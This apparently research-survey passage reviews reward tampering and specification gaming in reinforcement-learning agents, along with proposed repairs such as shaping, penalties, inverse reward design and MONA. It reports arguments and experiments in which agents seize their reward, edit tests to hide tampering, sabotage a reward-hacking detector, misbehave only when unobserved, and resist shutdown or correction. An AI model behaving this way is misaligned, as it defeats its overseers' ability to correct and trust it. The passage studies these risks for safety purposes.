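In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably try to take control of its reward, because it can't tell from its observations whether the designers want it to change the world or to produce the signal that reports on the world.

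In Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen uses a magic box to explain the problem. The box displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The reward could equal the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera. Both explanations fit everything the agent has seen so far, and they predict the same rewards as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

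In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen restates and defends the six premises:

1. The agent can come up with hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person can.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally, so it will run an experiment that is worth its cost.
3. It isn't so strongly biased towards the first explanation that it dismisses the second.
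4. It can test the two explanations cheaply, for example by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out taking lasting control of the reward, an agent with enough possible actions can probably find a way.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat people who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

A numerical example shows how the second, third and fourth premises combine. Suppose the box displays 0.6, running the experiment loses the agent 0.1 in reward, and the agent thinks there is only a 1% chance that the camera explanation is right. If it is right, controlling the camera will gain 0.4 on every later step. With γ = 0.99, those gains have a discounted total of 39.6, so the expected benefit of the experiment is about 0.40, four times the reward lost. With γ = 0.9, the expected benefit is only 0.036, less than the reward lost, so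 the agent won't run it. This is why Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, meaning agents that care only about the near future, as a possible defence.

The last two premises make the incentive dangerous. An agent that controls its reward still gains from making that control more secure, and people who might switch it off or repair the camera threaten that control. In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival, because the agent would compete with people for energy.

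Cohen's essay identifies cases where the premises fail. An agent that has only ever seen chess boards would have little reason to suspect that its reward comes from a computer's memory, which violates the third premise. An agent that has stopped learning can't run the experiment, and one that works in a sealed room with its operator may have no way to gain control of anything outside it. Cohen expects economic pressure to push most developers towards agents that keep learning and act in the real world.

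He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more, after adding up probabilities of survival that he considers generous. Of the 61 percentage points for survival, 48 come from guesses about whether governments or other groups will stop people deploying such systems. The figure is therefore mostly a political forecast, and rejecting it would not refute the six premises.

The most important objection is that a trained agent may not represent reward as a goal. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must work out in the first few attempts what earns reward and then do more of it. He argues that an agent that can do this in every game would also consider doing it outside games.

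This reply convincingly shows that an agent that must learn from reward as it acts will try to work out what counts as success. But the agent could learn to do this for the game without ever considering the computer that records the score. Whether it considers the computer depends on the third premise, which the example of the games does little to support. The reply is weaker still for models that developers train first and then deploy without further rewards.

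### The power-seeking theorem

Alexander Turner, whose argument that reward is not the goal appears in the previous section, had earlier proved a result with several colleagues that people often cite as evidence that capable agents will seek control. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines the power of a state as the average return an agent could achieve from it if it had a randomly chosen reward function and behaved optimally:

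$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\,V^*_R(s) - R(s)\,\big]$$

The average is over reward functions *R*, *V*\*<sub>R</sub> is the optimal value under *R*, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. The definition leaves out the state's own reward because the agent no longer has any choice about it.

Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one permanent state, or stay on and choose among three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward belongs to a state the agent can reach only by staying on. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will therefore stay on in three quarters of cases. If the rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, staying on has a power (the expected value of the best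 reward available) of 0.75, and being switched off has a power of 0.5.

The theorem generalises this count. If the options after one action include a copy of all the options after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the second. The theorem holds only if the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can observe them fully and behaves optimally, and the reward depends on the state. The version about long-run options also needs a discount factor close to 1.

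More power doesn't always make an action more likely to be optimal. In an appendix, the paper gives an example where one state has a power of 3/4 and another 2/3, but going to the more powerful state can be a detour. Similarly, a motorway junction may give access to more towns than a side road, even though the side road is the better route to most places a driver wants to go.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the result from optimal agents to agents whose return is always within ε of the best possible. A state with a large enough advantage in power keeps that advantage when the agent is slightly worse than optimal.

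Two limits matter more. First, nobody draws reward functions at random, and training doesn't pick policies at random from those that are optimal for some reward, so "three quarters of cases" is not the probability that a real agent will resist being switched off. Second, the result depends on what the reward can score. In a post that *Reward Function Design* summarises, Rohin Shah points out that any behaviour can be optimal for some set of preferences over whole histories. An agent could, for example, prefer to obey an instruction to switch off, whatever state that leads to.

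The theorem therefore shows that staying on is useful for many goals. This makes it more plausible that an agent that wanted to protect its reward would also resist interference, but it is not evidence that trained agents have goals of this kind.

### Penalising misconduct that someone notices

An agent may also learn to hide its behaviour from whoever or whatever computes the reward, without changing the reward program. *Reward Function Design* calls rewards "behaviorist" if they depend only on outward actions and the state of the world. The dust counter, game scores and unit tests are all behaviorist rewards. Byrnes argues that under such a reward, a penalty for lying and stealing looks exactly like a penalty for getting caught lying and stealing, and that a capable agent will end up avoiding only getting caught.

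Suppose a forbidden shortcut gains 1 point if nobody notices and costs 10 if someone does. With a probability *p* of detection, its expected reward is

$$(1-p) - 10p = 1 - 11p$$

The shortcut's expected value is positive when *p*, the probability of detection, is below about 9%. If detection is 50% likely in one situation and 1% likely in another, the shortcut is worth −4.5 in the first and 0.89 in the second. An agent with accurate estimates will behave well in the first situation and take the shortcut in the second. Deterring it in both would require a penalty of more than 99 points.

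Byrnes expects this to start with small, easily deniable violations. Each one that goes unnoticed brings reward, so the agent gradually learns that breaking rules in secret is a good idea in general. Eventually it might cooperate in the laboratory while waiting for a chance to copy itself elsewhere. He is mainly concerned with planning agents, but he thinks the argument also applies to future language models if they get their abilities overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

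Developers can respond by setting traps, which are opportunities that only appear to be unobserved. If at least one in ten of the agent's apparently safe opportunities is a trap, the probability of detection is above the 9% threshold and the shortcut is no longer worth taking. This works as long as the agent can't tell traps from real opportunities, and a more capable agent would probably be better at telling them apart.

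The agent might also learn a general dislike of breaking rules before it learns when violations go undetected. If it then never tries the shortcut, it never receives the reward for undetected misconduct. Byrnes's account allows for this, since an agent can keep goals that don't match its reward if it stops having experiences in training that would change them. The CoinRun experiments suggest that such a goal could be fragile, because moving the coin in 2% of the training levels was enough to change what the agent pursued. A small share of successful violations might likewise change the goal of an agent that dislikes breaking rules.

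Language models start from human writing, which contains many examples of people behaving well when nobody is watching. Byrnes treats human social instincts as evidence that a better kind of reward exists. He says he would refuse to destroy a planet of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea, even if nobody would ever know. In his view, people refuse because the brain's reward depends partly on what they are thinking, as well as on what they do. Human behaviour therefore shows that undetected misconduct need not become attractive to every learner, though not that a reward based only on outward behaviour would be enough.

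### Experiments on tampering

The causal analysis by Everitt and colleagues includes no experiments, and their conclusion calls for tests in settings where tampering is possible. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an early test with language models in 2024, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, beginning with telling users what they wanted to hear and ending with altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward, although they had never trained it to do so.

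The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%. In 7 of those it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A model that had not been trained on the series of tasks never tampered with its reward in 100,000 attempts, so that training probably caused the tampering. Training the model not to game the earlier tasks reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it.

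The setting was very artificial. The researchers designed every stage to reward gaming, put the reward code within the model's reach, gave the model a place to reason, and told it that nobody would read what it wrote there. The experiment shows that a habit of gaming can spread to tampering, but not how often this would happen if developers weren't trying to produce it.

Later models have interfered with scoring without such a series of tasks. In some runs of METR's 2025 evaluations, models tampered with the program that produces the score by altering the timer or the scoring code. METR's rates cover every kind of cheating, so they don't show how common tampering was. The theoretical arguments also concern agents that protect their reward over a long period, which is very different from altering one score.

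The sabotage that MacDiarmid and colleagues observed in 2025 comes closer to interfering with the people who correct the reward. The model tried to sabotage code that included a detector for reward hacking, and a weaker detector would make it harder for developers to find and correct a flawed reward. But the researchers had made cheating easy to learn, so the rate of sabotage, like Denison's rate of tampering, is not representative of ordinary training.

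The rates from these studies can't be read as a trend, because the studies measured different behaviour in different settings. A better test would give the same model three versions of a task: one where tampering raises the reward, one where it has no effect on the reward, and one where it lowers the reward. If the model tampered equally often in all three, it would probably be repeating a habit. If it tampered only when that raised the reward, the result would be much stronger evidence for the kind of agent that Cohen and colleagues describe.

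## Can the reward function be repaired?

Unwanted behaviour can come from inaccurate value estimates, from a reward function that leaves out part of what the designers want, from a goal that matched the reward only during training, or from tampering. A repair for one may not help with the others. The smallest change is to keep the existing reward and add others that help the agent learn.

### Helper rewards

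An agent that earns reward only at the goal may never reach it by chance, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used it to train an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

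Suppose such a reward gives 1 point for each metre the bicycle moves closer to the goal and deducts nothing when it moves away. A circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer on one half of the lap and takes it 60 metres away on the other, so each lap earns 60 points. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, 17 laps earn more than riding all the way there.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add helper rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state a number φ(*s*), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. On each step from *s* to *s′*, the agent receives an extra reward:

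$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

Over a run of *T* steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\phi(s_1) - \phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\phi(s_2) - \phi(s_1)] + \cdots = \gamma^T\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so these terms cancel. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, discounting shrinks the last term to 0 in the limit. If the task does end, the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0. That leaves −φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), which depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and does not affect which policy is best.

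The extra rewards can still make learning much faster. In the three-state chain where the agent can move on or quit, suppose the potentials of A, B and C equal their optimal values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With γ = 0.9, moving on then gives a total reward of 0 at every step, while quitting at A gives −0.81. An agent whose estimates start at 0 can learn not to quit at A after trying it once, before its value estimates reflect the reward at the end of the chain. A designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train an agent, but rough estimates of them can also speed up learning.

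Potentials also avoid the problem that Marklund and colleagues described, in which adding 7% of each state's value to its reward made the agent stay in an intermediate state forever. If the designer used those values as potentials instead, the agent would earn nothing extra by staying, because the potential wouldn't change, and completing the cycle would remain the best policy.

Potential-based shaping helps with slow learning and poor value estimates, but it also preserves mistakes in the original reward. In the simplified boat race, circling was worth 20.4 and finishing 8.2. If the boat's starting state in the lagoon has a potential of 5, shaping lowers these values to 15.4 and 3.2, so the boat still circles.

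Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, says that people often overlook the assumptions behind the guarantee, including that the agent stores its values in a table. He also found that 13 of 19 published papers on autonomous driving shaped their rewards. He examined eight of these 13 in full, and none used a recognised safe method or explained which part of the reward was there only to help learning. He recommends first writing a reward without shaping, then adding the helper rewards as a separate function, and plotting both returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the unshaped return falls, the helper rewards are misleading the agent.

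### Tuning the reward by trial and error

Most designers repair a reward by training an agent, watching what it does and changing the numbers. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward function this way.

The researchers studied the consequences in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function has four values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The simplest correct choice is 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, but a small reward for quenching thirst can speed up learning.

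Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 choices of the four numbers, after removing some that were obviously wrong. They trained agents with different discount factors, step sizes and learning algorithms, and measured how long the agents went without hunger. Some reward functions did well in one setup and badly in another, and their performance rankings were largely uncorrelated between setups. A designer who tunes a reward with one algorithm may therefore find numbers that suit only that algorithm.

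They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could, choosing the reward, the algorithm and its settings. By the researchers' measure, 68% of the experts overfitted their rewards, meaning the rewards worked well with the expert's own setup but worse with others. More seriously, 53% wrote rewards whose best policy differed significantly from what they wanted, even though the task was a tiny grid and they had four numbers to choose.

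Booth and colleagues trace many of these mistakes to experts who used the reward to grade how good each situation was. A learning algorithm adds rewards up, so sensible grades can produce the wrong behaviour. For example, an expert might give 1 for being fed, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being both hungry and thirsty. In a simplified version of the task, an agent eats for 10 steps, walks thirsty to the water for 6, then takes 7 steps to drink and walk back. It earns 15.6 points in 23 steps, or 0.68 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is free of thirst about 90% of the time, so it earns 0.72 per step. The expert ranked the situations correctly but set 0.8 too close to 1, so the agent earns more by never eating.

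Trial and error can address any failure the designer notices, but it doesn't identify the cause. In Jueng's grid with the pit at +5, for example, a designer who changed the reward would be compensating for poor exploration, and the new reward might be wrong for an agent that explores well.

### Checking a reward before training

Some mistakes in a reward function are easy to find with arithmetic. Knox suggests comparing the returns of two outcomes that everyone would rank the same way. For a self-driving car, staying parked is better than driving well and then crashing halfway through the trip. But if a reward function gives 1 point for each stretch of road completed and −1 for a crash, a car that completes four stretches before crashing has a return of 3, while a parked car has a return of 0. Of the nine published reward functions that Knox and his colleagues could test this way, seven gave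 the crash the higher return.

A reward can rank the outcomes correctly and still tolerate too much risk. Suppose a successful drive is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. If *p* is the probability of a crash, driving is better than staying parked whenever

$$10(1-p) - 50p > 0$$

Driving earns a higher expected reward than staying parked for any crash probability *p* below one sixth, so the best policy may be to drive even if the agent crashes on 16% of trips. To make the agent drive only if it crashed less than once in a million trips, the designer would need a crash penalty of about 10 million. Knox converts the break-even crash rate into kilometres per collision so that designers can compare it with the records of human drivers.

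One published reward for crossing an intersection gives +1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step. Even without the step penalty, crossing has a higher expected reward than staying put if fewer than one crossing in 11 ends in a collision.

Training software can also change the rewards. Many programs limit each reward to between −1 and 1, as van Hasselt and colleagues did in their Atari experiments. A penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision then becomes 1, the same size as the reward for arriving, and the agent will accept a crash on almost half its trips. Adding a constant to every reward can be just as damaging if episodes vary in length. If an agent receives −1 per step until it reaches the goal, its best policy is to get there quickly, but adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so the agent does best by avoiding the goal indefinitely.

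These checks find a wrong reward before any agent has learned to exploit it, so they take little effort and are worth doing. However, they cover only outcomes that the designer thinks to compare. The designer of a robot vacuum cleaner's reward would not compare a robot that cleans the kitchen with one that empties its bin and sweeps up the same dust again, unless they had already thought of that trick.

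### Penalising known exploits

Once designers know how an agent exploits its reward, they can penalize the exploit. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests this on a simulated cleaning robot in a 25-cell grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin, one piece at a time, or cover it with a rug. The written reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts cells that don't look dirty, so a cell with dirt under a rug counts as clean. The intended objective is the number of pieces that reach the bin.

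Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One always covered dirt, delivered none to the bin, and got a final sensor reading of 24.0, the maximum. The other took dirt to the bin, delivered 3.6 pieces on average, and got 23.9. Rewards based on the sensor reading therefore did not favor removing dirt over covering it.

Osei then trained one deep Q-network (DQN) on the sensor reward and another on that reward with a penalty of 2 each time the robot covered dirt or finished the run still carrying some.

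| Result of the trained policy | Sensor reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor reading, out of 24 | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Times the robot covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

The penalty is unlikely to be the only cause of the improvement. The penalised agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which Osei describes as part of the repair. The demonstrations were probably essential, because in an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote them in the agent's memory, and its deliveries fell back towards the level of the unpenalised agent. Separating the effect of the demonstrations from that of the penalty would require training an agent with the demonstrations but no penalty.

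Osei also proves an exact relationship for this grid. Every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered, covered, or picked up and never delivered, so

$$\text{gain in sensor reading} = \text{deliveries} + \text{penalised events}$$

This explains why the penalty fits the task so well. If we ignore discounting and shaping, subtracting 1 for each exploit would leave exactly the number of deliveries, which is the intended objective. Subtracting 2 leaves the number of deliveries minus 1 for each exploit. Osei could write such a penalty only by knowing in advance every way the sensor reading could differ from the objective. If the robot could also push dirt behind a cupboard, doing so would raise the sensor reading and no penalty would apply.

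Applying the same equation shows a mistake in the results. Osei reports that the final policy abandoned no dirt, but the accounting for that policy lists a gain of 3, with 2 deliveries and 1 penalised event. Since the robot covered nothing, it must have finished the run carrying a piece. The figures for the unpenalised agent are also inconsistent, because a reading of 23 means a gain of 3 but the accounting lists 2.

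A strict limit on penalised events would give a firmer guarantee. If the program stopped the robot after *K* such events, the number of deliveries could fall short of the gain in the sensor reading by at most *K*. Osei didn't test this version, and a robot that did nothing would also stay within the limit. The experiment shows that a penalty can help correct a wrong reward when the exploits are known. It used one layout for all training and testing, so it doesn't show that the robot would clean without using exploits in another room.

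### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer usually writes a reward with particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues therefore proposed that the agent should infer which intended rewards would have led a sensible designer to write that reward for the training environment, rather than obey the written reward everywhere.

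Let *R̂* be the written reward, *R* a possible intended one and π̂ the behaviour that *R̂* produces in the training environment. The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well there:

$$P(\hat R \mid R) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, J_R(\hat\pi)\big)$$

Here *J*<sub>R</sub>(π̂) is the return of that behaviour under *R*, and β measures how reliably the designer chooses well. The agent uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each possible reward is to be the intended one. If two possible rewards differ only in how they score something that never occurred in training, the written reward fits both equally well, so the agent remains uncertain which one the designer intended.

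Suppose the vacuum cleaner's designer tested it only in dry flats and gave no reward or penalty for driving through water. In a new flat, a puddle lies on the direct route to a kitchen with 5 grams of dust. With γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 4.5 under the written reward, and a detour two steps longer is worth 3.6. A robot that takes the reward literally drives through the puddle. If the robot instead assigns probability *q* to the puddle causing 10 points of damage, the direct route is worth 4.5 − 10*q*, so the detour is better once *q* is above about 9%.

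Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid where the designer's reward covered grass, dirt paths and a target, but not lava, which appeared only after training. An agent that optimised the reward as written often walked through the lava, while one that inferred a range of possible rewards and planned cautiously across them mostly avoided it.

The method is much less useful when the exploit already exists in the training environment. A vacuum cleaner trained in its designer's flat could learn that it earns the most reward by repeatedly emptying its bin. If it assumes that designers choose rewards that produce good behaviour in training, it should infer that its designer probably approves of this. Caution also has a drawback, because an agent that avoids everything new may refuse to cross a harmless rug.

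Booth and colleagues see their study as support for inverse reward design, because the experts didn't write exact descriptions of the task. That seems only partly right. The study shows that an agent shouldn't take a written reward literally, but more than half of the experts wrote rewards whose best policy was wrong even in the grid they were designing for. An agent that trusted them to get the training environment right would often be misled.

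### Discounting rewards that look unreliable

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses disagreement as a warning that a reward may be wrong. The agent keeps five separate value estimates for each action and also receives reward ratings from several annotators. It then chooses actions by an adjusted score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda\,(0.5\,\sigma_m + 0.5\,\sigma_h)}$$

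In this formula, μ is the average value estimate, σ<sub>m</sub> is the standard deviation of the five estimates, σ<sub>h</sub> is the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings, and λ sets how strongly the agent penalizes disagreement.

For example, suppose λ is 5 and the estimates average 40 for a trap and 8 for an honest route. If the trap's estimates have a standard deviation of 1 and its ratings have a standard deviation of 3, its score is 40 / 11, or about 3.6. If the honest route's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the annotators agree about it, its score is 8 / 1.5, or about 5.3, so the agent chooses the honest route. But if the annotators also agreed about the trap, its score would be 40 / 3.5, or about 11.4, and the agent would choose the trap.

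Singha tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid with three traps that gave a high written reward but were harmful under the intended reward. In the last 100 episodes of training, the agent visited traps 274 times on average, 93.6% fewer than DQN's 4,289.5. Three other methods, which penalise uncertain values, limit costs or restrict how quickly the policy changes, did no better than DQN.

These results are limited evidence about real reward functions because the annotators were programs, and Singha wrote one of them to give highly variable ratings at the traps. Their disagreement therefore marked the places the agent was supposed to avoid. A tougher test would include traps that every annotator rated highly. In a smaller experiment, an agent that did not use the annotators' disagreement still cut trap visits from 16.2 to 4, so the spread of its own estimates also helped. But five estimates of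 the same reward should move closer together as the agent gathers experience, and for the vacuum cleaner that empties its bin, all five could settle at 26.3.

It is also unclear how well the agent did its task. Its average written reward was 1.23, although reaching the goal was worth 10. Singha attributes the low average to the agent's avoidance of the traps, but the average doesn't show how often the agent reached the goal. The paper also reports another comparison on a grid of the same size, with 10 trap visits against 141. The proportional reduction is similar, but the totals are very different.

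Singha proves that learning from the discounted reward still converges, but only for fixed discounts. In the actual method, the discounts depend on estimates that change as the agent learns. Both this method and inverse reward design work on a wrong reward when the data show where it is likely to be wrong.

### Shortening the horizon

The vacuum cleaner would have no reason to empty its bin if the reward for the next sweep never affected its value estimate for emptying it. Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a training method on this idea in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns from the reward for its current step and from an overseer's judgement of how useful that step is likely to be later, but never from the rewards that actually arrive later.

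$$\text{ordinary target: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\quad \text{MONA target: } r + \text{approval}(s,a)$$

The robot can still do tasks that take several steps if its owner looks ahead when rating each action. Sweeping the hall gives a reward of 1 at once. Driving to the kitchen gives 0, but if the owner rates it at 4 because kitchens are usually dirty, the robot goes there. Emptying the bin onto the floor also gives 0, and the owner has no reason to approve of it, so its value estimate stays at 0 under MONA. Under ordinary training, that estimate would rise towards 23.7.

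Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training, unlike MONA, taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass. In another, a model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from the summary, with a reward that favoured a biased decision. Ordinary training taught the model to pass on information about the applicant's nationality through the summary, and MONA prevented this.

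The third setting was a grid in which the agent earned reward for pushing boxes into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the run after one box, but the agent could block the camera with a box and then push in more. The ordinary agent learned to do this, while the MONA agent delivered only one box. Blocking the camera is a simple form of tampering with the inputs, so MONA can help against tampering as well as a wrong reward.

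MONA agents earn less of the written reward in such tests because they don't use the exploit, and that loss is harmless. But they lose useful performance when a good plan looks bad to the overseer. If the owner thinks the kitchen is clean and rates the drive there at 0.5, the robot will sweep the hall for 1 point and miss a return of 4.5. With ordinary training, the robot would discover the dirty kitchen by going there. The overseer could avoid this loss by waiting to see what happened and approving whatever had worked, but that would restore the incentive to plan exploits over several steps.

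The method doesn't prevent exploits that earn reward within a single step. For example, if a program can pass the tests in one step by copying the expected answers from a file, training reinforces the copying. Breaking a task into smaller steps leaves fewer exploits of this kind, but the overseer has to judge more steps.

### Letting users adjust the reward

The most ambitious proposal, from David Silver and Richard Sutton's book chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), is to stop treating the reward function as fixed. They argue that agents will surpass people only if they learn from the results of their actions instead of from human opinions. An expert who grades a plan before anyone tries it can't reward a better plan that looks wrong to the expert. Silver and Sutton want to remove this limit, which MONA accepts for the sake of safety.

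One proposal is to base the reward on measurements in the world and let the user influence which ones count. If a user asks for help with fitness, a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken into one reward. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. The user then says how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts how it selects and combines the measurements. The agent learns from many measurements at the lower level, while a small amount of human feedback guides the reward at the upper level.

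Silver and Sutton present an adjustable reward as a safety benefit because people can correct it step by step if it is misaligned. If an agent told to make paperclips began to cause concern, people could change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. People already change targets when they notice someone gaming them. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, as with human goals, and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods.

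In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) replies that every reward the network could choose would be open to gaming. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a machine that shakes it. One rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner, and one rewarded for the user's satisfaction could pressure the user into giving good feedback. A better way of choosing among the available combinations doesn't help if they all lead to dangerous behaviour in a capable agent.

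This argument is strongest for an agent that can carry out all of these plans. For a weaker agent, the choice of reward matters a great deal, because a combination of several measurements may be harder to fake than one. Quick feedback also helps, because the user may notice the shaking tracker the same day and change the reward. If the only measurement is an exam five years away, the user may have no early warning that something has gone wrong.

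Byrnes's main objection is that repairs may come too late. He agrees that developers can now repair agents by training them, watching what they do, switching them off and changing the reward, and he expects this to keep working for some time. But an agent that plans well enough will treat a coming correction as another obstacle, and may hide what it is doing until nobody can correct it. Changing the reward afterwards works for a boat that circles in a lagoon, but not for an agent that has already copied itself to another computer.

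Byrnes doubts that early failures would warn developers in time, because developers would probably train away each visible sign of failure, declare the problem solved and continue. The remaining agents could then be those whose faults are hardest to see.

Whether an agent resists correction depends partly on how it plans, and Silver and Sutton's chapter doesn't specify this. An adjustable reward would be much safer with an agent that plans as if no correction will come, like the one that accepted correction in Everitt and colleagues' grid. But someone would have to design the agent to plan this way and show that it still does after training.

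Silver was more cautious in an interview that Byrnes quotes. He said he didn't claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe would take an enormous amount of research. He still thought an agent that understood people's distress could change course as soon as it began to cause distress. Byrnes answers that the reward program must measure distress somehow, and the agent can then earn more reward by interfering with the measurement.

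In the comments on Byrnes's post, one reader suggests that companies will have to solve specification gaming before they can build very capable agents. An agent that writes convincing papers with false results is useless as a researcher, so the flaw that makes it unsafe would also limit its abilities. Byrnes replies that people can withhold the reward until they are sure the work succeeded. For example, an owner could reward an agent for earning money only once the money had been in the bank for a while. This method would train a profitable agent without giving it any concern for people, and would work until the agent could seize control of the reward.

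Byrnes thinks the same delay would not work as well for AI safety research, because experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are correct. An agent rewarded for convincing them might learn to be convincing rather than right. The reader is more optimistic that people can check good work even when they couldn't have produced it. According to another comment, developers may get help with the harder cases if repairs keep working until AI systems can do reliable safety research, but they won't if repairs fail earlier.

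The evidence since then does not fully support either side. In the same discussion, Byrnes guessed that the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 was a minor problem that companies would soon correct with existing methods. More than a year later, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol still depended on how METR scored cheating. Trial and error has therefore been slower to fix such problems than even Byrnes, a critic of the approach, expected, though these failures were visible and developers could still change the training. Byrnes's prediction is about agents that can foresee and prevent such changes. He thinks a reward function that would make such an agent care about people probably exists, but says nobody has found one yet.
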